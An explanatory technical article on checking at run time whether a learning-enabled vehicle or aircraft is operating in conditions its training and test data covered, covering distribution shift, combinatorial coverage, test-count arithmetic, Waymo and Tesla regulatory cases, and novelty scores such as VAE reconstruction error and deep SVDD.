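# Checking at run time whether a machine's operating context was covered in training

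## What the check decides and the ideas it rests on

A novelty check runs while a machine is working and uses its sensor readings to decide whether the machine's training and test data covered the current conditions. Engineers add these checks to cars, aircraft and robots that rely on learned components, because the error rates they measured before deployment hold only in conditions like those in the data. Most of the research is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, though researchers in related fields use the terms anomaly detection, novelty detection or runtime monitoring.

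The machines are cyber-physical systems, meaning software that senses and moves something physical. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes their usual layout as a loop. A sensor such as a camera records the surroundings. A perception component extracts usable information from the raw signal, for example the distance to the car ahead, and a controller combines that with other measurements, such as speed, to choose an action. The action changes the state of the plant (the physical thing under control), and the sensor then records the new scene. Any part whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules is a learning-enabled component. Some designs have only one, a network that maps camera images directly to steering and braking.

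Because of the loop, a bad prediction affects the next input. A wrong distance estimate leads to the wrong braking force, which puts the car somewhere it should not be, and the next image is taken from there.

### An emergency-braking car

A simple braking system that Cai and Koutsoukos built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, illustrates most of the ideas. A car approaches a stopped car from about 100 metres away, at 90 to 100 km/h. Twenty times a second, a neural network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a learned controller brakes to stop between 1 and 3 metres short. CARLA has a precipitation setting that runs from 0 to 100, and every training image came from settings between 0 and 20, which is light rain. On test images, the distance estimate was off by 0.56 metres on average. The simulated rain changes only the camera images, not the car's physical behaviour,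 so any failure caused by heavy rain comes from its effect on those images.

An average error of 0.56 metres is tolerable when the car aims to stop at least a metre short, a margin Cai and Koutsoukos chose with that error in mind. But the average is almost no help in estimating the error when precipitation is 60. The reason is statistical and requires a few definitions.

A distribution $P$ assigns probabilities to pairs $(x, y)$, here an image and the true distance that goes with it. Roughly, it describes how often each kind of situation turns up. A sample is a finite batch of pairs drawn from $P$, and the draws are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the others. When the $n$ test pairs are independent draws from $P$, the average error of the network $f$ on them approaches the expected error under $P$ as $n$ grows:

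$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(x_i)-y_i| \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\,|f(x)-y|.$$

The value of the right-hand side depends on the distribution $P$. Suppose a share $w$ of all driving takes place in heavy rain, where the average error is some unknown $e$. The overall error is then $(1-w)\cdot 0.56 + w\cdot e$. Since no test image shows heavy rain, we cannot tell from the test whether $e$ is 0.6 metres or 10. (In one simulated run with heavier rain, the error climbed to almost 11 metres and the car crashed.) Collecting a hundred times as many light-rain images would make the 0.56 more precise but would not help us estimate $e$.

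Heavy rain is rare, so $w$ is small when averaged over all trips, but for a driver caught in a storm it is 1 until the storm ends. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in many weathers, while a vehicle on a particular trip will probably meet only one kind of weather.

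Independence also fails, less obviously, within the data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Images of the same runway look so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set, so they split by runway, with 6,410 training images from 22 runways and 1,458 validation images from 5 others. The effective sample size for estimating how the network will perform on a new runway is therefore closer to 5 than to 1,458.

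An operating context is the set of conditions in which the system works at a given time, such as weather, light, place, traffic and the state of the sensors. A novelty check tries to decide whether that context is covered, meaning that both the training data and the test data represent it well enough for the measured error rate to apply. It is not enough for the training set to contain something similar.

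### Three regions that are easy to confuse

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle sets these conditions. The vehicle must recognise them while driving, including rain and snow, fog, time of day and light intensity, and must stop safely when it reaches their boundary. Because an ODD is a statement of intent, the maker of the braking car could write "daylight, any rain" into it even if it had no images of heavy rain to train on.

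The region that the data cover is a different thing, and it has no sharp edge. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a standard picture-classification dataset in steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Saying at which step the images left the training distribution involves a choice. Guérin and colleagues note that, strictly, only the training images themselves are certain to be inside it. One cleaner definition they consider calls a set of images out-of-distribution (OOD) when the model's accuracy on that set drops below a preset threshold. Under this definition, whether images are OOD depends on the whole set and on the particular model, so it works rather well for contexts but badly for single images.

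Then there is the model scope, the set of inputs on which a given component is right. Guérin and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$. For a distance estimator exact equality is too much to ask, and one would accept $|f(x)-\Omega(x)| \le \tau$ for some tolerance $\tau$, perhaps half a metre. If engineers retrain the network, its scope moves, even though the ODD and the data have stayed put. And no monitor can simply look the scope up during operation, since that would require the correct answer, and a car that had the correct answer would not need the network. (The term is not quite settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a paper of 2026, applies "out-of-model-scope" to inputs for which the network's internal features lack the content its predictions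 rely on.)

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw these relations as nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the system could possibly meet in the world. Inside it lies C, the ODD. Inside C lies M, the part of the ODD that the learned model represents, and M has holes in it, which they label B. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe:

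- A Chinese traffic sign lies in W but outside C. The maker never intended the car to read it.
- A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images lies inside C but outside M. The car is supposed to read it, and the data were too thin.
- A sign that the model failed to learn, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, lies in B. More data of the same kind may not help, because the fault is in the training.

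Hodge and colleagues count the holes in B as OOD with respect to the model. Dario and colleagues call them in-distribution errors and keep "OOD" for gaps in the data. This disagreement over terms matters in practice because a check that compares inputs with the training data may detect the rare sign but is unlikely to react to the unlearned one. The nested picture also leaves out a case that Guérin and colleagues stress, in which a model generalises beyond its training data. At precipitation 25 the braking car is outside its data but may still estimate distances well. If it does, an alarm would reduce availability without preventing any error.

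Real datasets don't nest as neatly as the drawing, either. When Dario and colleagues checked the training set of a runway-image collection against the ODD they had written for the landing task, only 7,868 of its 12,212 images, about 64%, fell inside. They discarded the rest before training. If they had kept those images, a novelty check could have passed a flight path outside the ODD because it resembled the training data. This is one reason they recommend separate monitors: written rules on position and attitude for the ODD, a statistical check on the images for the data region, and a check on the network's internal values or outputs for the model scope.

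### How the world moves away from the data

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one the system meets in operation. The joint distribution factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Either factor can change, so shifts can be classified by which ones do.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the distribution of correct answers for a given input, $p(y\mid x)$, does not. Heavy rain in front of the braking car is the standard case, because the rain changes the images but a car 40 metres away is still 40 metres away. Other examples are night driving after training by day and a camera that has started to blur.

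Semantic shift means new kinds of object or scene. For example, the stopped obstacle might be a combine harvester when the distance estimator was trained only on ordinary cars. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) discuss a similar case in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, in which the range of distances is the same as in training but a vehicle of unfamiliar size or shape produces a different image at each distance. A network that has learned to judge distance partly from apparent width will then make systematic errors.

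Concept shift is the hardest of these for a novelty check to detect, because $p(x)$ stays the same while $p(y\mid x)$ changes. The same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose a car uses a learned model to predict its deceleration from speed and brake pressure. As the brake pads wear, the same speed and pressure produce less deceleration, so the model's predictions become wrong even for inputs that appeared many times in training. A check that reads only those inputs cannot detect this, however good its statistics are, because the input distribution has not changed. It would also need another measurement, such as the actual deceleration.

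In label shift, the frequencies of the correct answers change. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector taken to a country with more pedestrians. Each street scene may look ordinary, with only the proportions differing from those in training.

Authors use the same terms differently, which makes results harder to compare. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both label shift and concept shift, while Dario and colleagues use it for changes in what a scene contains. Dario and colleagues' narrower usage seems preferable here because it separates shifts that alter the sensor reading from shifts that may not. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most work in the field uses "out-of-distribution" to mean new classes of object, and only some of it covers covariate shift. A detector with an excellent published score may therefore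 never have been tested in rain.

### A novel input and a novel context

Even in light rain, the braking car occasionally encounters an image unlike its training data. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's simulated runs, the novelty measure jumped when the car passed a speed-limit sign and fell back a moment later, although the training data covered the operating context throughout. More training images would not eliminate such jumps, since the data will always lack some object.

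A ten-minute downpour puts the same defect in every image, and the resulting errors probably go in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Sinha and colleagues ask how to tell such consistent errors from sporadic ones that a system can tolerate, and how many missed detections in a row it takes to cause a failure. Checking a single image can't answer either question, because both depend on a sequence of images.

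Familiar inputs can also appear in an unfamiliar context. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and to request a confirmation check occasionally. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests all came at once, a backlog formed, and the delayed cars added to the congestion. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had planned for single dark junctions, and the procedure had coped with smaller outages, but this time many more junctions were dark at once, along major corridors of the city. A check on single camera images would probably have found little unusual. Waymo's remedy was to send the cars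 information about regional outages, so that they get the context from outside their own sensors.

### From sensor reading to fallback

A working novelty check is a chain of steps. In the braking car it runs like this:

1. The camera delivers an image, one every twentieth of a second.
2. The check computes a novelty score, a number that says how unlike the training images this one is.
3. It compares the score with scores from a calibration set, which consists of covered images kept out of training (Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040). The share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one is the conformal p-value. If only 20 of the 2,040 reach it, the p-value is about 0.01.
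4. If the score is high enough, or equivalently the p-value low enough, the reading counts as a flag.
5. The check accumulates evidence over several readings and raises an alarm when there is enough of it. Cai and Koutsoukos do this with a running statistic that grows only when small p-values pile up, so that one road sign should not set it off.
6. The alarm hands control to a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or switching to a simpler controller.

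Step 5 filters out road signs by waiting, and at 100 km/h the car travels about 28 metres during each second of that wait.

The last step is the one that detection researchers most often leave to others. Sinha and colleagues object because a robot always has to do something next, whatever its monitor reports. For example, a delivery drone that lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable may land on a busy road. They argue for designing the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together.

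Regulators also examine both the detection and the warning that should follow it. In October 2024 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driver-assistance software FSD, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. It has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The alleged defect is that in poor visibility the software fails to detect its own degraded state and fails to warn the driver properly. The file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In a follow-up request NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence on how well the software detects glare, fog and airborne dust and alerts the driver to them. A correct detection does not help a driver who has to take over unless the warning comes in time.

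## Stating which contexts the data cover

Glare, fog and airborne dust, the conditions NHTSA asked Tesla about, are easy to name in advance. It takes more work to find out how much of the training and test data contain them, and in which combinations. Engineers have to do this before they build a novelty check, because otherwise nobody can say when it ought to raise an alarm. The job has four steps:

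1. List the context variables, meaning every condition that might change the learned component's error, and divide each into levels (for light, say, day and night).
2. Note which sensor or outside source can measure each variable while the machine is working.
3. Label every training and test recording with its levels, and count the recordings in each combination.
4. Write down the combinations with too few recordings, and decide whether to collect more data, exclude the combination from the ODD or leave it to the novelty check.

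For a real car with the emergency-braking system described above, the first two steps might produce something like this:

| Context variable | Run-time measurement | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Illuminance sensor, or clock and position | Low sun can dazzle the camera while overall illuminance is normal |
| Rain | Windscreen rain sensor, weather service | A weather service describes a region, not a street |
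| Road type | Satellite position and a map | The map may be out of date |
| Camera condition | Image sharpness, self-test | A smear may spoil only part of the image |
| Type of obstacle | Only the camera and the learned component | The rule depends on the component it should guard |

Obstacle type still belongs on the list, because people can label the recordings by hand afterwards. But the car can't independently determine the obstacle type while driving, so it has to rely on a score computed from the image.

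Each level should be narrow enough that the error is about the same throughout it. If the engineers of the simulated braking car had divided rain into only "dry" and "wet", light rain and downpours would both count as "wet", and their light-rain images would make the table show heavy rain as covered. Engineers can only find out whether a level is narrow enough by testing, so they may have to redraw the levels after the first results.

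### A gap that single variables do not show

The next table uses invented counts for three variables with two levels each. Each row is one cell, meaning one combination of levels.

| Light | Rain | Road | Training journeys | Test journeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day | Dry | City | 420 | 110 |
| Day | Dry | Motorway | 310 | 80 |
| Day | Wet | City | 95 | 25 |
| Day | Wet | Motorway | 60 | 0 |
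| Night | Dry | City | 140 | 35 |
| Night | Dry | Motorway | 85 | 20 |
| Night | Wet | City | 30 | 8 |
| Night | Wet | Motorway | 0 | 0 |

Every level of every variable occurs in both the training and the test data. The training data also contain every pair of levels, including wet nights in the city, dry nights on the motorway and wet days on the motorway. But they contain no wet nights on the motorway, when the road reflects headlights and lorries throw up spray. A network that works for each pair could still fail in those conditions, and a check that compares each variable separately with its range in the data would let the car continue.

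Kuhn, Raunak, Kacker and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary of an article from 2024, borrow a measure for such gaps from software testing. A $t$-way combination fixes the levels of $t$ variables, so "night, motorway" is a 2-way combination. Let $D_t$ be the set of $t$-way combinations that occur somewhere in data set $D$. With $k$ variables of $v$ levels each, the combinatorial coverage is

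$$\mathrm{CC}_t(D)=\frac{|D_t|}{\binom{k}{t}\,v^t}.$$

The training journeys above cover all 12 pairs and 7 of the 8 triples. The test journeys cover 11 pairs and 6 triples. The missing pair is rain with a motorway.

Set-difference combinatorial coverage, a variant for comparing two data sets, is the share of combinations in a target set $T$ that a source set $S$ lacks, $|T_t \setminus S_t|/|T_t|$. Swapping the two sets generally changes the result. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the measure with two collections of satellite images, one of 21,151 and one of 10,849, and a model that decides whether an image contains an aircraft. A model trained on the larger collection lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller collection did just as well on the larger. They report that the set-difference measure could have predicted this, since a small collection can contain combinations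 that a large one lacks. The example is a single pair of data sets explained afterwards, so it is better evidence that size is a poor guide to coverage than that the measure predicts accuracy in general.

A full table of ten variables with four levels each has $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, cells, and an eleventh variable multiplies that by four. There are only $\binom{10}{2}\cdot 4^2 = 720$ pairs of levels and 7,680 triples. Each journey covers 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen journeys can cover every pair, whereas filling the full table would take over a million.

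Tracking only pairs or triples of conditions assumes that most failures need just two or three conditions to coincide. This assumption comes from ordinary software, and it is less clear that it holds for a neural network reading thousands of pixels. Engineers can make the full table somewhat smaller by removing cells that are impossible or outside the ODD. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full table for the three or four variables most likely to interact, and to track pairs and triples for the rest.

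Combinatorial coverage also has a simpler limitation, which is that it counts a combination as present after a single recording.

### How many tests a cell needs

The invented data contain 60 journeys on wet motorways by day for training and none for testing. The network may well have a low error in this context because it was trained on such journeys, but only test journeys can show whether it does.

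An overall test result does not show how the network performs in a small cell, because large cells dominate the total. Suppose the network failed on 3 of the 8 test journeys through the city on wet nights, and on no others. Its failure rate would be 37.5% in that cell but only 1.1% over all 278 test journeys.

A cell can also have test data but no training data. If engineers tested the network on a wet motorway at night and it did well, they would have direct evidence that it generalises to that cell. The cell would still not count as covered in the sense used here, and a novelty score based on the training data would probably flag it. The engineers could add some of the new journeys to the training set, retrain, and test on fresh ones.

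How many test journeys are enough? Call a journey a failure if the distance estimate is ever wrong by more than some tolerance, and let $p$ be the unknown share of journeys in the cell that fail. If the test journeys are independent draws from that cell, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Suppose $p$ were 1% or more. Then a clean run of $n$ journeys would have probability at most $0.99^n$, and we want that to be no more than 5%:

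$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

If 299 independent journeys produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For other small rates $p$, the number of failure-free journeys needed is $n \approx 3/p$, or about 3,000 for a bound of 0.1%. If one journey fails, the 1% bound requires 473 journeys in total.

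The 95% means that the procedure would wrongly clear a cell whose true rate is 1% or worse at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a particular cell's true rate is below 1%. It also applies to only one cell at a time. To be 95% confident in the bounds for all eight cells together, engineers can divide the 5% allowance by eight, and then each cell needs 505 clean journeys.

Solving the formula for the failure rate shows that a cell with few journeys supports only a loose bound. If all 278 test journeys were failure-free, they would bound the failure rate for that mix of driving at about 1.1%. The 8 failure-free journeys in the city on wet nights would bound the rate there at only 31%. Meeting the 1% standard in every cell of the million-cell table would take over 300 million journeys. In practice, engineers have to either reduce the ODD or merge cells and argue that the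 error is similar across them.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe. The templates include "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold, which are useful for recording remaining doubts. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, and they list insufficient test coverage as one source of doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. In a context table, an empty test cell undercuts the claim that the measured error rate applies, so more test driving is needed. A cell with 3 failures in 8 journeys comes close to rebutting that claim, so the system needs retraining or a narrower ODD.

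### Splitting by journey or by place

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent, which video frames are not. At twenty frames per second, 299 frames cover about 15 seconds of one drive. If the car makes an error in one frame because of a smeared lens or a strange reflection, it will probably make an error in the next.

A standard approximation shows the size of the effect. With $n$ frames in total, $m$ frames per journey and a correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two frames from the same journey, the effective number of independent frames is

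$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Ten journeys of 1,000 frames each, with $\rho = 0.5$, are equivalent to about 20 independent frames. Even with $\rho = 0.1$, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to only about 99.

As with the runway images, shuffling frames before splitting them would put near-copies of training frames into the test set. The network could then score well by memorising the drives it trained on, and the test error would be a poor guide to its performance on a new drive. Engineers avoid this by assigning each drive entirely to one set or the other. The calibration set for the novelty check also needs to come from drives not used in training, because otherwise ordinary new drives will look unusual by comparison.

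Whether to split the data into training and test sets by day, district or city depends on what the engineers want to claim. A robotaxi that stays within one mapped city will drive known streets on new days, so splitting by day is probably enough, and holding out whole districts might make the results too pessimistic. A claim about unfamiliar cities requires a test set with cities that are absent from the training data. Journeys through the same storm also need to stay on the same side of the split, because their weather conditions are not independent.

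Splitting the data properly makes the sample look much smaller. Even if Dario and colleagues' runway detector had worked perfectly on all five validation runways, and those runways had been chosen at random from all the world's runways, the result would only support the claim that the detector fails on fewer than 45% of new runways.

### Rules on declared variables

With the table written, the simplest run-time check reads the declared variables and compares them with it. On an aircraft, such a check might require the position to lie within an approach corridor, the attitude (pitch and bank) to stay within limits, and illuminance and visibility to exceed set minimums. Torens and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center work on checks of this kind. If $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are the measured variables, the usual rule passes a context when

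$$a_i \le z_i \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

These limits apply to each condition separately, so they accept every combination of values within them, even those the data don't cover. For example, the rule accepts a wet motorway at night, although the invented table has too few journeys for that combination. The check can avoid this by looking up each combination in the table and rejecting those with too few journeys, but this requires a longer list.

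Rules need no training, and each alarm comes with its reason, such as "illuminance below minimum". On an aircraft, rules can also use position and attitude, which come from instruments other than the camera and so are unaffected when the camera is blinded.

The rules cannot account for conditions that nobody declared, such as an insect on the lens. They also rely on indirect measurements. A rain sensor, for example, measures drops on one patch of glass, which is only loosely related to how the rain affects the camera image. Dario and colleagues add that ODD monitors may miss failures of the learned component within the permitted limits. They also point out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain, so it is optimistic to expect a complete list of its conditions from them.

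One response is to define the rules in terms of the image itself. Dario and colleagues describe limits on brightness and contrast. They also describe a proposal to project the aircraft's position into the image and set limits on the runway's geometry in the image. These rules are closer to the network's input, but they do not help with conditions that a machine must first recognise, such as a closed lane.

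### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Any list of conditions for a robotaxi would include floods and roadworks. Waymo issued recalls over both in 2026, and the filings describe a different kind of failure for each.

The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted in May, an empty robotaxi reached an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed, so the failure was in its response. The same day, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation through weather-related controls and changes to its maps. This rule on declared variables keeps cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, so it does not depend on a car detecting and responding to the water in front of it.

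NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covering 3,871 vehicles, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Neither this filing nor the flood filing mentions training data, so neither is evidence that the data lacked such roads.

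Waymo's June remedy was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Every affected vehicle had the new software by 29 June. But eight closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, according to the next recall's documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

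Starting 11 November, California's motor vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide. The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still developing a remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

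By the end of June, "freeway construction zone" was a named condition with software written to recognise it, yet cars still drove into closed lanes that autumn. Excluding closed lanes from the ODD does not keep a car out of a closure it fails to recognise. The context table therefore needs a measured miss rate for each excluded condition. By the same arithmetic as before, bounding that rate at 1% takes 299 independent closures without a miss. The three cars of 9 November entered the same closure on Highway 101, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

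## Computing a novelty score from sensor data

To notice conditions that nobody declared, such as an insect on the lens, a check has to compute its novelty score from the sensor reading itself. (Some authors flip the sign and speak of a confidence score, which is higher for familiar readings.)

Researchers usually compare novelty scores by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect novelty score has an AUROC of 100%, and random scores give 50%.

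### Simple statistics of the image

The cheapest scores use a handful of numbers that describe the image as a whole:

- Mean brightness falls at night and rises in glare.
- Mean saturation, the strength of the colours, drops in fog and snow.
- Entropy measures how widely the brightness values spread. If $p_k$ is the share of pixels at brightness level $k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. A uniform grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, and an image that uses all 256 levels equally has 8.
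- Edge strength, the average difference between neighbouring pixels, drops when the lens is dirty or out of focus.

Engineers compute each statistic $s_j$ on the training images and keep the range $[l_j, u_j]$ that contains, say, 99% of the values. The score is then the largest overshoot, relative to the width of the range:

$$A(x) = \max_j \frac{\max\big(l_j - s_j(x),\; s_j(x) - u_j,\; 0\big)}{u_j - l_j}.$$

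The novelty score is zero when every statistic is within its range. With four statistics, up to 4% of the training images will fall outside at least one range. The check stores only eight limits and makes one pass over the pixels.

This is enough to catch a blocked lens, dazzling sun or a dark road when all the training took place by day. It won't catch a combine harvester in ordinary daylight, because the brightness and edges of the whole image hardly change. Whether it will catch rain is harder to predict, since streaks add edges while spray removes them. A smear in one corner may also go undetected because it barely changes the average. Engineers can compute the statistics separately for each part of the image, but then there are many more ranges, and more images from covered contexts will fall outside at least one of them by chance. Because each range is checked separately, unfamiliar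 combinations of values can still pass, just as they can with separate limits on declared variables.

### Distance to the nearest training images

A more direct approach is to look for similar images in the training set. If $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$ are the $k$ training images closest to the new image $x$, the nearest-neighbour score is their average distance:

$$A_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(j)} \rVert .$$

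Cai and Koutsoukos reject this score for their braking car because the car would have to store its training data. They had 8,160 training images, far fewer than a car maker would have. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, so 8,160 of them would take up about 1.2 gigabytes at one byte per number. A plain search would read all of that twenty times a second.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity. If the camera tilts slightly, pixels change along every edge in the image, although the scene is the same.

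Both problems shrink if the check compares features instead of raw images. Features are the numbers that a neural network computes from an image on the way to its output. With 384 features per image, the features for the same training set come to about 3 million numbers.

Nearest-neighbour scores require no assumption about the shape of the training data. If the data form two clusters, one for day and one for night, an image from the gap between them gets a high score. However, a single stray training image, perhaps one with a smeared lens, gives every image close to it a low score. Averaging over several neighbours reduces this effect.

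### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, and then rebuilds the image from them. If engineers train it only on covered images, it should rebuild those images well and others badly.

Cai and Koutsoukos use a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each latent variable its encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single value. The check draws a random latent vector $z$ from this distribution, $q(z\mid x)$, and the decoder turns it into an image $\hat{x}$. Training maximises

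$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it keeps the latent variables close to a standard normal distribution $p(z)$. The novelty score is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction:

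$$A_{\mathrm{VAE}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

The check stores the network's weights but no training images. Cai and Koutsoukos drew 5 to 20 samples of $z$ for each camera image, which gives several scores to accumulate but multiplies the computing time.

In their simulated runs with increasing rain, detectors based on this score caught all 92 runs that went beyond the training range, with at most 2 false alarms in the other 108. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) later got much worse results in *CODiT*. They trained detectors on clear daytime drives in the same simulator, then used image-editing software to add weather to test drives. The VAE detector's AUROC was 52% for fog, 53% for snow and 51% for night, so it was almost useless. Kaur and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the result is plausible because fog and darkness remove detail, and an image with less detail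 is easier to rebuild.

A high reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean the situation is dangerous. Cai and Koutsoukos tested a network that steers a car directly from camera images, with black lines painted on the road to mislead it. Their method detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them.

### Distance from a learned centre

A VAE learns to rebuild images, and the novelty score is a by-product. Deep support vector data description (deep SVDD) trains a network $\phi$ for the detection itself. The network maps each training image to a point, and training pulls these points towards a fixed centre $c$ by minimising

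$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \lVert W^{\ell} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the second term keeps the weights $W^\ell$ of each layer small. The score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, $A_{\mathrm{SVDD}}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$.

The network could trivially make the first term zero by mapping every image to $c$, but it would then detect nothing. To prevent this, the designers leave out the constant (bias) terms that would let the network output $c$ regardless of its input. They also choose $c$ before training, as the network's average output on the training images.

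Deep SVDD stores one network and one point, and needs a single pass per image. In the rain tests, it was about as accurate as the VAE and took far less time. But it produces only a distance, while a VAE also gives engineers a reconstruction, so they can see which part of the image it got wrong.

### Naming the factor that changed

An alarm is more useful if it also reports what caused it. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated car whose steering network had never been trained on heavy rain. At a precipitation setting of 60, the network made wrong steering predictions and the car hit a side wall. If the check could identify rain as the cause, the car could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar (laser ranging) instead of the camera.

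Ramakrishna and colleagues' detector is a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term in the training objective by a factor $\beta$ greater than 1. This encourages different latent variables to respond to different features of the scene. If $\beta$ is too high, the latent variables carry hardly any information. In an example with 30 latent variables, this happened by $\beta = 1.9$, so the researchers search automatically for $\beta$ and the number of variables together.

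They then work out which latent variable goes with which factor:

1. They group the training scenes so that one factor, such as rain, varies more than the others within each group.
2. For every image they compute the KL divergence of each latent variable from the standard normal distribution. With mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ it is $\mathrm{KL}_i = \tfrac12(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln \sigma_i^2 - 1)$.
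3. For each scene they average the change in $\mathrm{KL}_i$ from one image to the next.
4. The latent variables whose average differs most between the scenes of a group become detectors, and the most sensitive of them becomes the indicator for that group's factor.

Only the encoder has to run during operation. A latent variable with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ adds nothing to the score, while one with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ adds about 2.3.

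The method needs labelled data in which the factors vary separately, and it can identify only factors that someone has labelled. Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that real driving datasets often have vague labels and images in which several factors change together, so a person had to set the thresholds for grouping the images. In Kaur and colleagues' comparison, the β-VAE's AUROC was 98% for snow and 96% for night, but 41% for fog. A value below 50% means that foggy images tended to receive lower novelty scores than clear ones.

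### Using the predicted quantity

The scores so far depend only on the image. Cai and colleagues also use the distance that the braking car's network predicts. In their "VAE for regression", the expected distribution of the latent variables depends on the predicted distance $c$, so $p(z \mid c)$ replaces the fixed standard normal $p(z)$. The model therefore learns which images go with which distances.

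They also weight the reconstruction error, because a plain squared error counts a badly rebuilt cloud as much as a badly rebuilt car. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces the prediction back through the network and gives each pixel a relevance $r$ according to its contribution. The weighted score is $\lVert r \odot (x - \hat{x}) \rVert^2$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

Cai and colleagues tested both versions on 50 novel runs of each kind, and the figures here are for 10 samples per image:

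| Change from the training data | Runs missed, plain error | Runs missed, weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain setting between 30 and 100 | 0 | 0 |
| No training images at 15 to 45 metres | 11 | 2 |
| Lead car twice the normal size | 0 | 0 |

The weighting helps most with the missing distances, perhaps because images at those distances differ from the training data mainly in the size of one car. But the weighted version raised 3 false alarms in 50 ordinary runs, while the plain version raised none.

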